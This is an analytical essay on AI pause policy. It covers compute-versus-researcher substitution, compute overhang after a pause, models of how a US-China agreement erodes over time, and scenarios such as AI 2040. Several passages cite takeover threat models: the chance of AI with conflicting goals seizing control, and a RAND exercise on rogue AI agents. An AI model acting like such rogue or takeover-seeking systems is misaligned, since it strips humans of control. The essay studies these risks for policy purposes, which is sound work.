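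One reason to think compute and researchers are complements is that AI research is experimental. Researchers have to run tests to learn which methods work in a large model, and new ideas need more testing once the easy ones have been found. The University of Chicago team's finding supports this view, as do studies of other industries, where estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4. If it held for AI research, it would limit progress in AI methods to six times today's speed, however many AI researchers a company had.

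Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide, because those studies measured the effect of somewhat more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Better methods make experiments need less compute, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. Researchers also need only one productive approach, and they can choose whichever depends least on compute. Forethought considers a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

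The world can run fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than total compute. Forethought's best historical argument is that progress in methods should have slowed if such experiments were essential, and it has not. But the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period, which may have hidden part of the effect. Forethought itself gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

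In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well compute substitutes for researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought much more compute per employee. The size of that shift implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (ρ = 0.61), which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

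Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive even as the price of computing fell, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

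The data are too weak to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Their second version is meant to measure the effect of the number of large experiments a company could run, which is the ratio of research compute to training compute. They warn that this version could be badly wrong because it holds that ratio constant.

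Whether the inputs are substitutes matters more for some rules than for others. If a cap takes nine-tenths of the compute from both experiments and AI researchers, both inputs fall tenfold, and so does research effort in the formula, whatever the value of ρ. Human researchers and better methods would reduce the loss, but AI labour could not replace the experiments, because the company would have less of it as well. Larsen and Dean's cap covers both uses. A limit on experiments or training runs alone would be much easier to offset if the inputs are substitutes.

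The nine-month rule instead restricts AI labour and does not limit compute for experiments, so its effect is largest if labour can replace experiments and small if experiments are the bottleneck. A government that does not know which is true could adopt both kinds of limit, and at least one of them should work.

Better data could narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would show the total compute used for capability research. But those figures would combine experiments and training runs, so they would not show the ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

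Spending records alone would not separate cause from effect, because companies buy more compute and hire more people at the same time. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. For instance, a company could randomly assign some research teams a tenth of the usual compute and extra AI agents, then compare how much each team improves a model. That would measure substitution at today's level of AI labour, but the forecasts depend on substitution at a thousand times that level, where the table's three cases differ most.

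## What happens when a pause ends

Compute overhang largely determines how much of the delay from a temporary limit lasts. Overhang is the room to raise capability quickly that builds up while a rule restricts development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute. If a rule caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations, and a developer could carry out a 10²⁸ run on the day the rule ends, the overhang is one factor of ten.

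### What decides the size of an overhang

After a pause, developers might recover none of the lost growth, as with the temporary stop in the earlier fourfold-growth example, or all of it, as with the full catch-up. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between and doubts that history offers a good test. Such a test would need a technology with an input like training compute, whose growth an outside force paused.

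Companies would probably keep buying chips for a while during a pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that it obtains most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before use. Later purchases depend on whether customers can use the chips freed from research. Anthropic describes its compute as one interchangeable pool, but also warns that some of its dedicated infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs. A developer that can sell the freed capacity has a reason to keep expanding during a pause, so a pause that costs the developer little may leave a large overhang.

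Engineers can keep improving chips and methods during a pause on large training runs, so felipecalerof expects capability to "snap back" afterwards. If affordable training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, the effective compute of the largest possible run rises fourteenfold during a one-year pause.

A paused developer also loses some of the experience and resources that drive progress. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had learned from one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. More capable models also bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, and they speed up research directly. AI Impacts therefore considers a complete catch-up even less realistic than it first appears.

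An overhang does no harm while the rule holds, but it becomes dangerous if the rule ends abruptly, perhaps because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it for fear of a foreign rival. AI Impacts calls a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. According to felipecalerof, the overhang itself makes a sudden end more likely, because as chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the ceiling, and each would gain more by doing so.

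### A 12-month pause in Gan's model

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a simple way to calculate how much of a pause survives as a lasting delay. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period and advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^½

K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses for capability research. φ(F) measures how productive research is when the lab's best model has capability F. Research capacity is (x·K)^½, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. If the share stays the same, research capacity doubles every 12 months.

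Dividing both sides by φ(F) separates the equation. The time integral of research capacity then depends only on the capability levels at the two ends, so reaching a given level always takes the same total amount of research capacity, whenever the lab supplies it. With capacity set to 1 at month 0, the total by month t is

∫₀ᵗ 2^(v/12) dv = (12/ln 2) · (2^(t/12) − 1)

The constant 12/ln 2 cancels out of comparisons, so the bracket can serve as the unit of work. Suppose a lab would finish at month 24 without a pause. The whole job then takes 2² − 1 = 3 units, and by month 12 the lab has done 1. It pauses for a year with 2 units left. When it restarts at month 24, its research capacity is 4, twice what it was at month 12. It finishes in month T, where

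2^(T/12) − 2^(24/12) = 2

This gives 2^(T/12) = 6, so T is 12·log₂ 6, or about 31. The remaining work takes seven months after the pause instead of 12, so a 12-month pause delays the lab by seven months.

The delay differs from one milestone to the next. The last row assumes that the lab has more work to do after month 24.

| Milestone due without the pause | Arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Just after month 12 | month 24 | 12 months |
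| Month 18 | month 27.3 | 9.3 months |
| Month 24 | month 31.0 | 7.0 months |
| Month 36 | month 39.9 | 3.9 months |

An analyst who checked only the first new model after the pause would find that the pause had gained the whole year. The table also shows that, during catch-up, progress that would have taken six months, from month 18 to month 24, now takes 3.8 months, which leaves less time to study the more capable models.

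An earlier pause causes less delay. If the same lab paused at month 0, it would finish only 3.9 months late, because the lost year would be the one with the least research capacity. A pause at month 18 would delay it by 9.3 months. In Gan's own scenario, where takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of takeoff by 5.2 months. Growth in compute also makes a partial limit less effective. In the same scenario, halving the share of compute used for research delays the end of takeoff by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute stayed constant.

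Six months is a fast doubling time for compute. Gan calls it illustrative and notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If compute instead grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Edelman and Ho estimated for OpenAI's compute stock in 2025, the pause from month 12 to month 24 would delay the lab by 8.6 months.

### Limiting chips and lifting the rule gradually

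Gan's formula can also show how much the answers to the earlier questions matter. Each row below changes one assumption about the same pause.

| Assumption | Finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps doubling every six months, and all limits lift at month 24 | month 31.0 | 7.0 months |
| A tenth of the research compute stays in use during the pause | month 29.1 | 5.1 months |
| Compute doubles only once during the pause | month 33.3 | 9.3 months |
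| Compute stops growing during the pause, then resumes its old growth | month 36.0 | 12.0 months |
| After the pause, a cap lets research compute double every four months from its month 12 level | month 34.6 | 10.6 months |
| After the pause, a cap lets research compute double every six months from its month 12 level | month 36.0 | 12.0 months |

Because the pace scales with the square root of compute, a tenth of the usual compute supports nearly a third of the usual pace. A pause with a modest exemption for research is therefore much weaker than the size of the exemption suggests.

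One reply to the overhang argument is to limit chip production as well. If the stock of compute stays level, the lab restarts with the capacity it had when it stopped, and the full year of delay lasts. But felipecalerof considers the drawbacks large, since preventing the construction of chip factories would hurt the wider economy and restricting what companies and academics may research would be politically difficult. The limits would also need to begin early, because chips already ordered or under construction would keep arriving for some time after the pause began.

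Another response is to raise the limit gradually. AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for how a limit will end, for instance by letting it rise slowly or by moving to safety audits of training runs. Gan works out a version in which a lab waits a year and then follows the same path it would have taken at full speed. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half. The rest can go to safety research or customers, as under the compute allocation rules in the earlier simulations.

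Gradual release preserves the delay only while the government enforces it. Under the six-month cap in the table, the lab always has four times as much compute available for research as it is allowed to use, so the overhang never shrinks. Under the four-month cap, the allowed compute would catch up with the available compute at month 48, long after the lab had finished. felipecalerof notes that a tax on research compute releases some of the pressure automatically, because developers become willing to pay more as the returns to research rise. The tax then restrains them less each year unless the government raises it.

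Customers bear much of the loss in Gan's version. If all the spare compute goes to safety research, they receive no service until takeoff ends at month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If safety research is productive enough, they lose 4.1% under a milder plan with a 7.5-month wait.

### Research done during the pause

A pause may be worthwhile even if developers later catch up, because safety researchers can use the time. In Gan's model the chance per month of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

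[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term is the danger of running a model of capability F for a month. The second is the danger of moving to a more capable model. This danger stops during a pause. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers at every later capability level.

Each month of a short pause reduces total hazard by m·A − w, where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause reduces total hazard by 0.117. Late in takeoff, the current model is already dangerous and little hazard lies ahead, so pausing after month 15.9 increases total hazard. This calculation assumes that the lab then follows its old path at its old pace.

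These figures depend on judgements, mostly those of the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and 40% under its proposed limit on each company's risk. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would also lower the chance from 75% to 40%. The model therefore isn't evidence that a pause would have this effect. It is more useful for comparing pauses. For example, moving the paused research compute into safety work raises the safety budget elevenfold but the rate of learning only 2.2-fold, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

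The best time to start a pause depends on how well early lessons carry over to later models. If they carry over fully, Gan finds that an immediate pause is best. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops applying, the best start is month 9.2. Waiting until then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so the date matters fairly little even in this case.

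In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. The lab waits with a fairly safe AI model, then uses its extra compute to pass quickly through the levels where each month is dangerous. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

In this result, rapid catch-up is an advantage, while people who worry about overhang see it as the main danger. The disagreement is about the k(F) term. Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, but acknowledges that catching up could add risk if rushed gains are more dangerous. AI Impacts, like the AI Futures Project, expects time to be most valuable when AI is close to dangerous capabilities.

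### Why an agreement may weaken with time

A pause agreed between rival countries has a further problem, because the agreement may become harder to sustain before its planned end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing methods that spread from the leader. Its speed is a + δ·G, where a is its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that spreading methods close each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

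(1/δ) · ln(1 + δ·G/a)

months. Catching up takes longer than six months because less remains to copy as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project estimated about 12 months, which in this formula means that copying initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps growing, so after a year the follower could do its own research twice as fast. The ratio of 3.9 falls to 1.95, and the catch-up time falls to about 8.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as capability rises, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The leader looks as far ahead as before but has less than half the time to respond if the follower breaks the agreement.

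To connect this with the decision to cooperate, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1 for a race and 3.2 for advancing alone without a response. Monitoring reports a violation at an average rate of m per month. Over a response time of w months, a violation therefore goes unanswered with probability e^(−m·w). Countries comply if

e^(−m·w) · (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1

which requires m·w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27·m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. Together these conditions require a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, and after that Gan's example no longer supports cooperation.

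| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the pause pays less than the race, which pays 1. The pause in *AI 2040*, by comparison, lasts five years.

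The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. It also changes if the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and verifies this. In Gan's illustration, matched research lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. The payoff from cooperating is then 2.6, breaking the agreement is less tempting, and a response time of 5.4 months is enough.

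| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | never |

The half-cost case stops at month 31.8 because, after that month, the planned 36-month pause would end before a violator could catch up.

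These dates come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. Gan says no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control. If the example's assumed risks of catastrophe are replaced with those from Gan's own takeoff simulation, cooperation can be supported only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing looks so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a violation, and the follower knows this. The general direction is more robust, because the catch-up time must fall whenever the follower's research capacity grows and the gap stays fixed.

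In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks the agreement at the start overtakes the paused leader after a year, but the leader still finishes takeoff first, at month 39.6. This is because the follower can no longer copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's pace. The violation therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its lead before either country finishes. "Supportable" is a weak standard, because at the minimum level of monitoring that meets it, a violation still has a 68% chance of succeeding, just low enough to make it unattractive.

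The replies to the overhang argument also apply to agreements. Safety research done during the pause gives both countries more to lose by ending it, as the case of matched research shows. Limits on chip production would address the cause directly, since in the model the catch-up time falls only because compute grows. Slowing the spread of methods would also help. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs them lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Countries could also schedule the restart earlier or require faster detection as the pause goes on. A requirement to detect violations within ten months would be adequate at the start, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too slow a year later, when it needs 8.6.

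## Written scenarios of an agreed slowdown

Gan's formulas show how soon a rival could catch up during a pause. A written scenario follows events year by year, so it also has to cover how two governments would come to agree on a pause, who would count the chips, and what would happen to the economy in the meantime. The most detailed scenario of an agreed slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its main story, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, until 2040. Without their deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed within about a year.

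### The slowdown in *AI 2040*

Plan A is a conditional forecast in the form of a story, in which the AI Futures Project recommends the policy and predicts its consequences. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario in the post *AI 2040*. They describe it as what should happen, not what will, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

The scenario's predictions are conditional on more than the signing of a deal. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the US government makes only good choices throughout, while other governments behave as they naturally would, even if that means trying to thwart the United States. The predictions thus describe a deal followed by a decade of good American decisions, and the outcome would probably be worse with ordinary ones.

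Most of the figures in this table come from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a column for the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL. The compute figure for 2029 follows from a threshold in the scenario, where 0.001% of the world's compute is about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

| Year | Policy | Compute and economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election | Data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget |
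| 2029 | The United States and China agree a deal, and all new training runs pause | World compute is about 280 million H100-equivalents |
| 2030 | Research restarts in public, under joint rules | |
| 2032 | | Output grows about 50% in one year, and AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value |
| 2034 | A threat to destroy data centres backs the deal | World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents |
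| 2035 | Capability pauses at the level of top human experts | AI and robots do about 85% of all work by value |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and progress towards superintelligence resumes | The lowest American income is $10 million a year |

The break in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) combines several of the simple shapes: a stop in 2029, slower growth from 2030, a ceiling in 2035 and a release in 2040. The first stop has no fixed length, and it ends in January 2030 because the governments have become confident that nobody can steal the new models. Larsen says they could have stayed paused if they had been less sure, but the plan requires them to agree eventually on whether such theft can be prevented.

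These limits apply to what AI can do, and the number of chips keeps rising. Compute grows from 280 million H100-equivalents to 60 billion in five years, a 214-fold increase, or about 2.9-fold a year. Dean projected growth of only 2.25-fold a year through 2027 without a deal. A forecaster who looked only at a chart of compute would therefore see an acceleration where the scenario has a slowdown. The scenario's compute growth depends on a boom in robot production. If compute instead grew 1.7-fold a year, as Dean's figures imply for the years after 2027, it would reach about 4 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, a fifteenth of the scenario's figure.

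#### Counting the chips

The first year of the deal is mostly an inventory. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies can keep running existing models, but inspectors fit the data centres with devices that check for new training. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

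The hidden one per cent is still a lot of compute. In the scenario, it comes to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in 2029, which equals ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute available to China. But the hidden share shrinks as legal compute grows, and by 2034 the same chips would make up only about 0.005% of the world total. Alexander puts the untracked share slightly higher, at 1.5%, and reports the project's calculation that a secret programme would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage.

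From 2030, new chips in the scenario go to two kinds of data centre, which Kokotajlo described in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. One kind serves customers and stays private. Its chips have slow connections between them, which makes it very inefficient for training. The other kind is for research and training, and the companies publish everything they do there, so outsiders can see how each model is trained and companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders.

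Alexander gives three reasons for not making the slowdown much longer. The deal might collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. The secret programme might succeed. Chips and methods also keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. Alexander's time limits range from a decade or two for the deal to a few decades for better technology, and none is specific to 2040.

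#### What happens if the deal breaks

Because the countries keep building chips, Plan A creates a very large compute overhang, which Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes the step from automated research to superintelligence about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. By that guess, the scenario's 214-fold increase would shorten a takeoff from a year in 2029 to less than four weeks in 2034. Larsen instead cites the project's simulations, in which a tenfold cut in compute caused a sixfold slowdown. If that ratio also held for increases, the takeoff would last less than a week.

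The safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's new chips are within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapsed, each side would lose those chips and return to roughly the compute it had in 2029.

Destroying the chips would not fully return the world to its 2029 state, because companies would still know every method published since. The scenario's governments try to limit this problem by steering progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. The rule that companies publish their research works against this aim, because it gives everyone each new algorithm. Larsen suggests that someone write a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, which would be easier to enforce and leave less to fuel rapid AI progress if the agreement failed.

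#### Checking the economic figures

The scenario's boldest predictions are economic. Fees for permits to run chips and robots fund a dividend of $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. The share of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

The scenario's dividend of a million dollars for each of about 265 million adults comes to $265 trillion. Suppose US output, about $30 trillion in 2025, grew 3% a year until 2031 and 50% in 2032. Suppose it then doubled every year, roughly the pace in Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Output in 2035 would be about $430 trillion, and the dividend would be about three-fifths of it. The scenario's figures are possible on these assumptions, but only if the government collects most of what AI and robots produce.

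They also change easily. In the version Alexander described in July, the dividend reached $1.6 million in 2035. By October the 2035 figure had fallen by more than a third, but the recommended policy was the same.

### The other plans and *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario has a new president choose among five plans in 2029 and describes what happens under each. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimated how long takeoff would last, from the automated coder to AI capable of seizing control, and how likely people would be to avoid a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with theirs. Hamamoto reports the median estimates.

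| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal with China | about 6 years | 72% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C, with domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% |

Under Plan B, the president merges the main American AI companies into one project. Cyberattacks on China are followed by physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI and risking a war. Under Plan C, the American and Chinese governments discuss a deal, but the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company pauses briefly, then resumes as its competitors catch up. Plan D has almost no slowdown.

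Under Plan S, a shutdown, China and the United States ban frontier training and research into better algorithms, while existing models keep running. The table has no estimates for this plan. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to it and thinks it might be better than Plan A, but prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so. By then, safety researchers would have had less advanced AI to study, and less help from it, than under Plan A. Plan S should therefore appeal more to anyone who expects agreements to last. Gan's example, in which cooperation weakens within two years, counts against both plans.

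Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, and the table shows why they can't be used to work out how much a given delay reduces the risk of a takeover. Plan C lengthens takeoff by little more than a month compared with Plan D, but adds 15 percentage points to the chance of avoiding a takeover. Plan A adds almost five more years and another 32 points. Most of the gain between D and C must come from something other than time, such as how seriously companies take safety.

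The project's forecasters also disagree about individual plans. Their estimates of the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C range from about 20% (Ryan Greenblatt) to about 70% (Larsen and Kokotajlo), a spread slightly wider than the gap between the best and worst plans in Lifland's table. They could still all rank the plans in the same order, and the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

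For the later years of Plans C and D, the scenario refers readers to *AI 2027*, which the project published in April 2025. That earlier scenario was a forecast, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each step the writers chose what they considered most likely to happen next. According to the website's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. After AI automates AI research in 2027, the story splits into one ending in which the race continues and humanity loses control, and another in which people slow down at a crucial moment and things turn out well.

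The slowdown in *AI 2027* is a late emergency measure taken while the United States is ahead, whereas the one in *AI 2040* is an international policy that begins a year before full automation. Comparing their good endings therefore mixes differences in policy with differences in starting date. The gap between the default dates, 2027 and 2030, was partly deliberate, since the project wanted its scenarios to cover a range of possible timelines.

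Kokotajlo considered 2030 late when the scenario came out, and the project's November forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that is right, a deal in 2029 would come two years too late. To keep the order of events in Plan A, governments would have had to agree in 2026.

### Where policy enters other scenarios

Other sets of AI scenarios treat policy less directly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five scenarios based on two variables: whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two possible endings. A law could affect either variable, but so could many other things, so a forecaster can't isolate the law's effect by comparing two of the scenarios.

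In the CFG future where progress levels off, the cause is financial. Geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty make investors cautious, companies take years to work AI into their business, and private funding for huge training facilities disappears. AI capability might follow much the same path as under a legal limit, but what happens afterward could be quite different, because developers who lack money would build up less unused compute than developers held back by law.

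Anthropic's *2028* centres on export controls. Its two scenarios differ in how far the United States restricts China's access to compute, so they concern a slowdown that one country imposes on another, whereas in Plan A both governments accept the same limits. The scenario in which Anthropic's preferred policy succeeds is also the one in which Anthropic's own position is stronger. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but a rival company could have written two equally coherent scenarios that led to the opposite conclusion.

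*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, contains five scenarios built from six uncertainties. It leaves out British policy so that officials can test a policy in each scenario. International cooperation varies between the scenarios, and it changes the consequences of AI more than its pace. AI keeps progressing in both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In "Augmented Growth", international standards keep most systems secure and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", cooperation is much weaker, many people lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad.

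This approach suits a government that mostly has to adapt to decisions made in Washington and Beijing. It is less useful for judging an agreed slowdown, because that requires at least one scenario in which the agreement changes how fast AI develops. By contrast, *AI 2040* describes one agreement in great detail, but a British minister would learn little from it about preparing for cases in which nobody signs.

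### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project describes a test for policy proposals, which is to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The project thinks many AI policies fail this test because the writer runs into difficulties that were not visible in the abstract version.

To write a scenario of a two-year stop on large training runs, the author has to decide who checks data centres in the first month, what companies do with their idle chips in the sixth, and how much compute they may use on the day after the stop ends. People could debate whether a pause is a good idea without noticing that the proposal has no rule for restarting, but the author could not continue the scenario past month 24 without one.

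Writing a detailed scenario can bring out problems that a short policy paper could easily leave unmentioned, such as missing chips. In Plan A, the first inventory fails to trace about 1% of chip sales to a final location. Investigators find half of these chips with satellite images, and for the rest both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Plan A also raises some problems it doesn't solve, including the conflict between publishing algorithms and being able to reverse progress.

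After publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the plot until the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would probably come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. In August the project proposed such domestic rules, including the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research.

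The test's obvious weakness is that the writer controls the plot. Someone who can't write a plausible success may have found a flaw in the policy or may lack imagination, while a plausible success is one path that seems consistent with the writer's own assumptions. The AI Futures Project also wrote the unhappy endings of the plans it opposes, and a supporter of Plan C might have written a better ending for it. The project acknowledges that people have little reason to apply the test fairly, since it exposes flaws in their own policies and takes a lot of work to apply to anyone else's. Larsen has asked others to write competing scenarios, including a shutdown, domestic regulation first, an arms control treaty for chips, and a single international project to develop frontier AI.

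A plausible story may also be very unlikely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before. Every step will seem natural to the reader, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 60% per step, it is 0.6%. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, so readers can't judge the odds of Plan A's scenario by how well it is written. Plan A puts those odds at 3% to 15%.

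The dated parts of a story can still be scored. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. That is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, but it tests only the baseline before the story splits, so it provides no evidence about how a slowdown would work. The predictions in Plan A about the deal can't be tested unless governments sign something like it.

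### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials or organisations in an invented crisis and decide what to do, while a facilitator manages the discussion. This takes some control of the plot away from the writer. The AI Futures Project drew on such exercises for both of its scenarios. They can help most where the plot depends on another party's consent. For example, a person playing China might refuse a deal that the writer had assumed China would accept, or ask for something the writer never considered.

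RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, about artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do a wide range of tasks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each exercise presents an acute crisis that is also a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants formed a mock committee of the National Security Council and advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

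Four runs can reveal options and misunderstandings, but they can't show how often a government would choose a particular response. If real committees chose a response half the time, all four runs would still produce it about 6% of the time. The participants also know that their decisions have no consequences. These exercises cover the first response to a crisis, whereas Plan A depends on governments keeping an agreement for more than ten years, through several elections and changes of leader.

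### Objections and replies

Many readers could not tell which parts of *AI 2040* are goals and which are there for realism. Thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects a wide range of objections, including this objection from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised on the scenario before publication and calls Plan A an "optimistic forecast". Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement helps careful readers, but few people who read a story will also look up a table of its assumptions.

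In the scenario, alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, becomes a science in 2038. People begin to trust AI in 2039 and give it control in 2040, the date in the title. Ngo would prefer a much slower process, and according to thezvi, so would the scenario's authors. Alexander says the final step to superintelligence comes soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative, and could wait until 2100 if necessary. The 2040 date is therefore one of the figures that the authors defend least.

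Ngo advised removing the dates after the deal, since readers would remember 2040 and forget the reasoning. Early coverage gave this worry some support. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the proposal as slowing everything down, although Plan A includes explosive economic growth and rapid progress up to the level of top experts. thezvi replied that a scenario without dates would attract more ridicule. Dates also make it possible to score a forecast. Dating events relative to a milestone, such as "one year before full automation", would keep most of that benefit, and such dates would have remained usable after the project changed its forecast in November.

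A more serious concern is that one vivid scenario may keep readers from considering others. Ngo thinks the scenario takes a race between the United States and China too much for granted and so makes cooperation seem naive. Larsen answers that people in Washington already think in those terms. Both points can be true, and Kokotajlo concedes part of Ngo's case in his second thoughts about domestic regulation. A reader of the launch post pointed out a different omission, that the government might simply take over the AI companies. Plan B does include a merger under presidential control, but nobody in the scenario combines that with a deal with China.

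Other critics doubt that the deal is politically feasible. One doubted that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Another thought China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a treaty that fixed it in second place. thezvi answers that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. This is true, but many agreements that governments never signed looked impossible too, so it can't show that this one is likely. The objection about China matters more, because the data centres could go in another country, but the deal can't work without China's consent.

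Several objections concern the speed of AI. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who seriously doubts that 50% economic growth in a single year is realistic. thezvi also finds the economic forecast too optimistic, but thinks the recommendation holds without it. That seems right for the inspections and the limits on training, but is less clear for the politics, because Alexander's case for the plan relies on a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, including people who dislike the restrictions. With 5% growth, governments would be asking voters to accept the same limits in return for much less.

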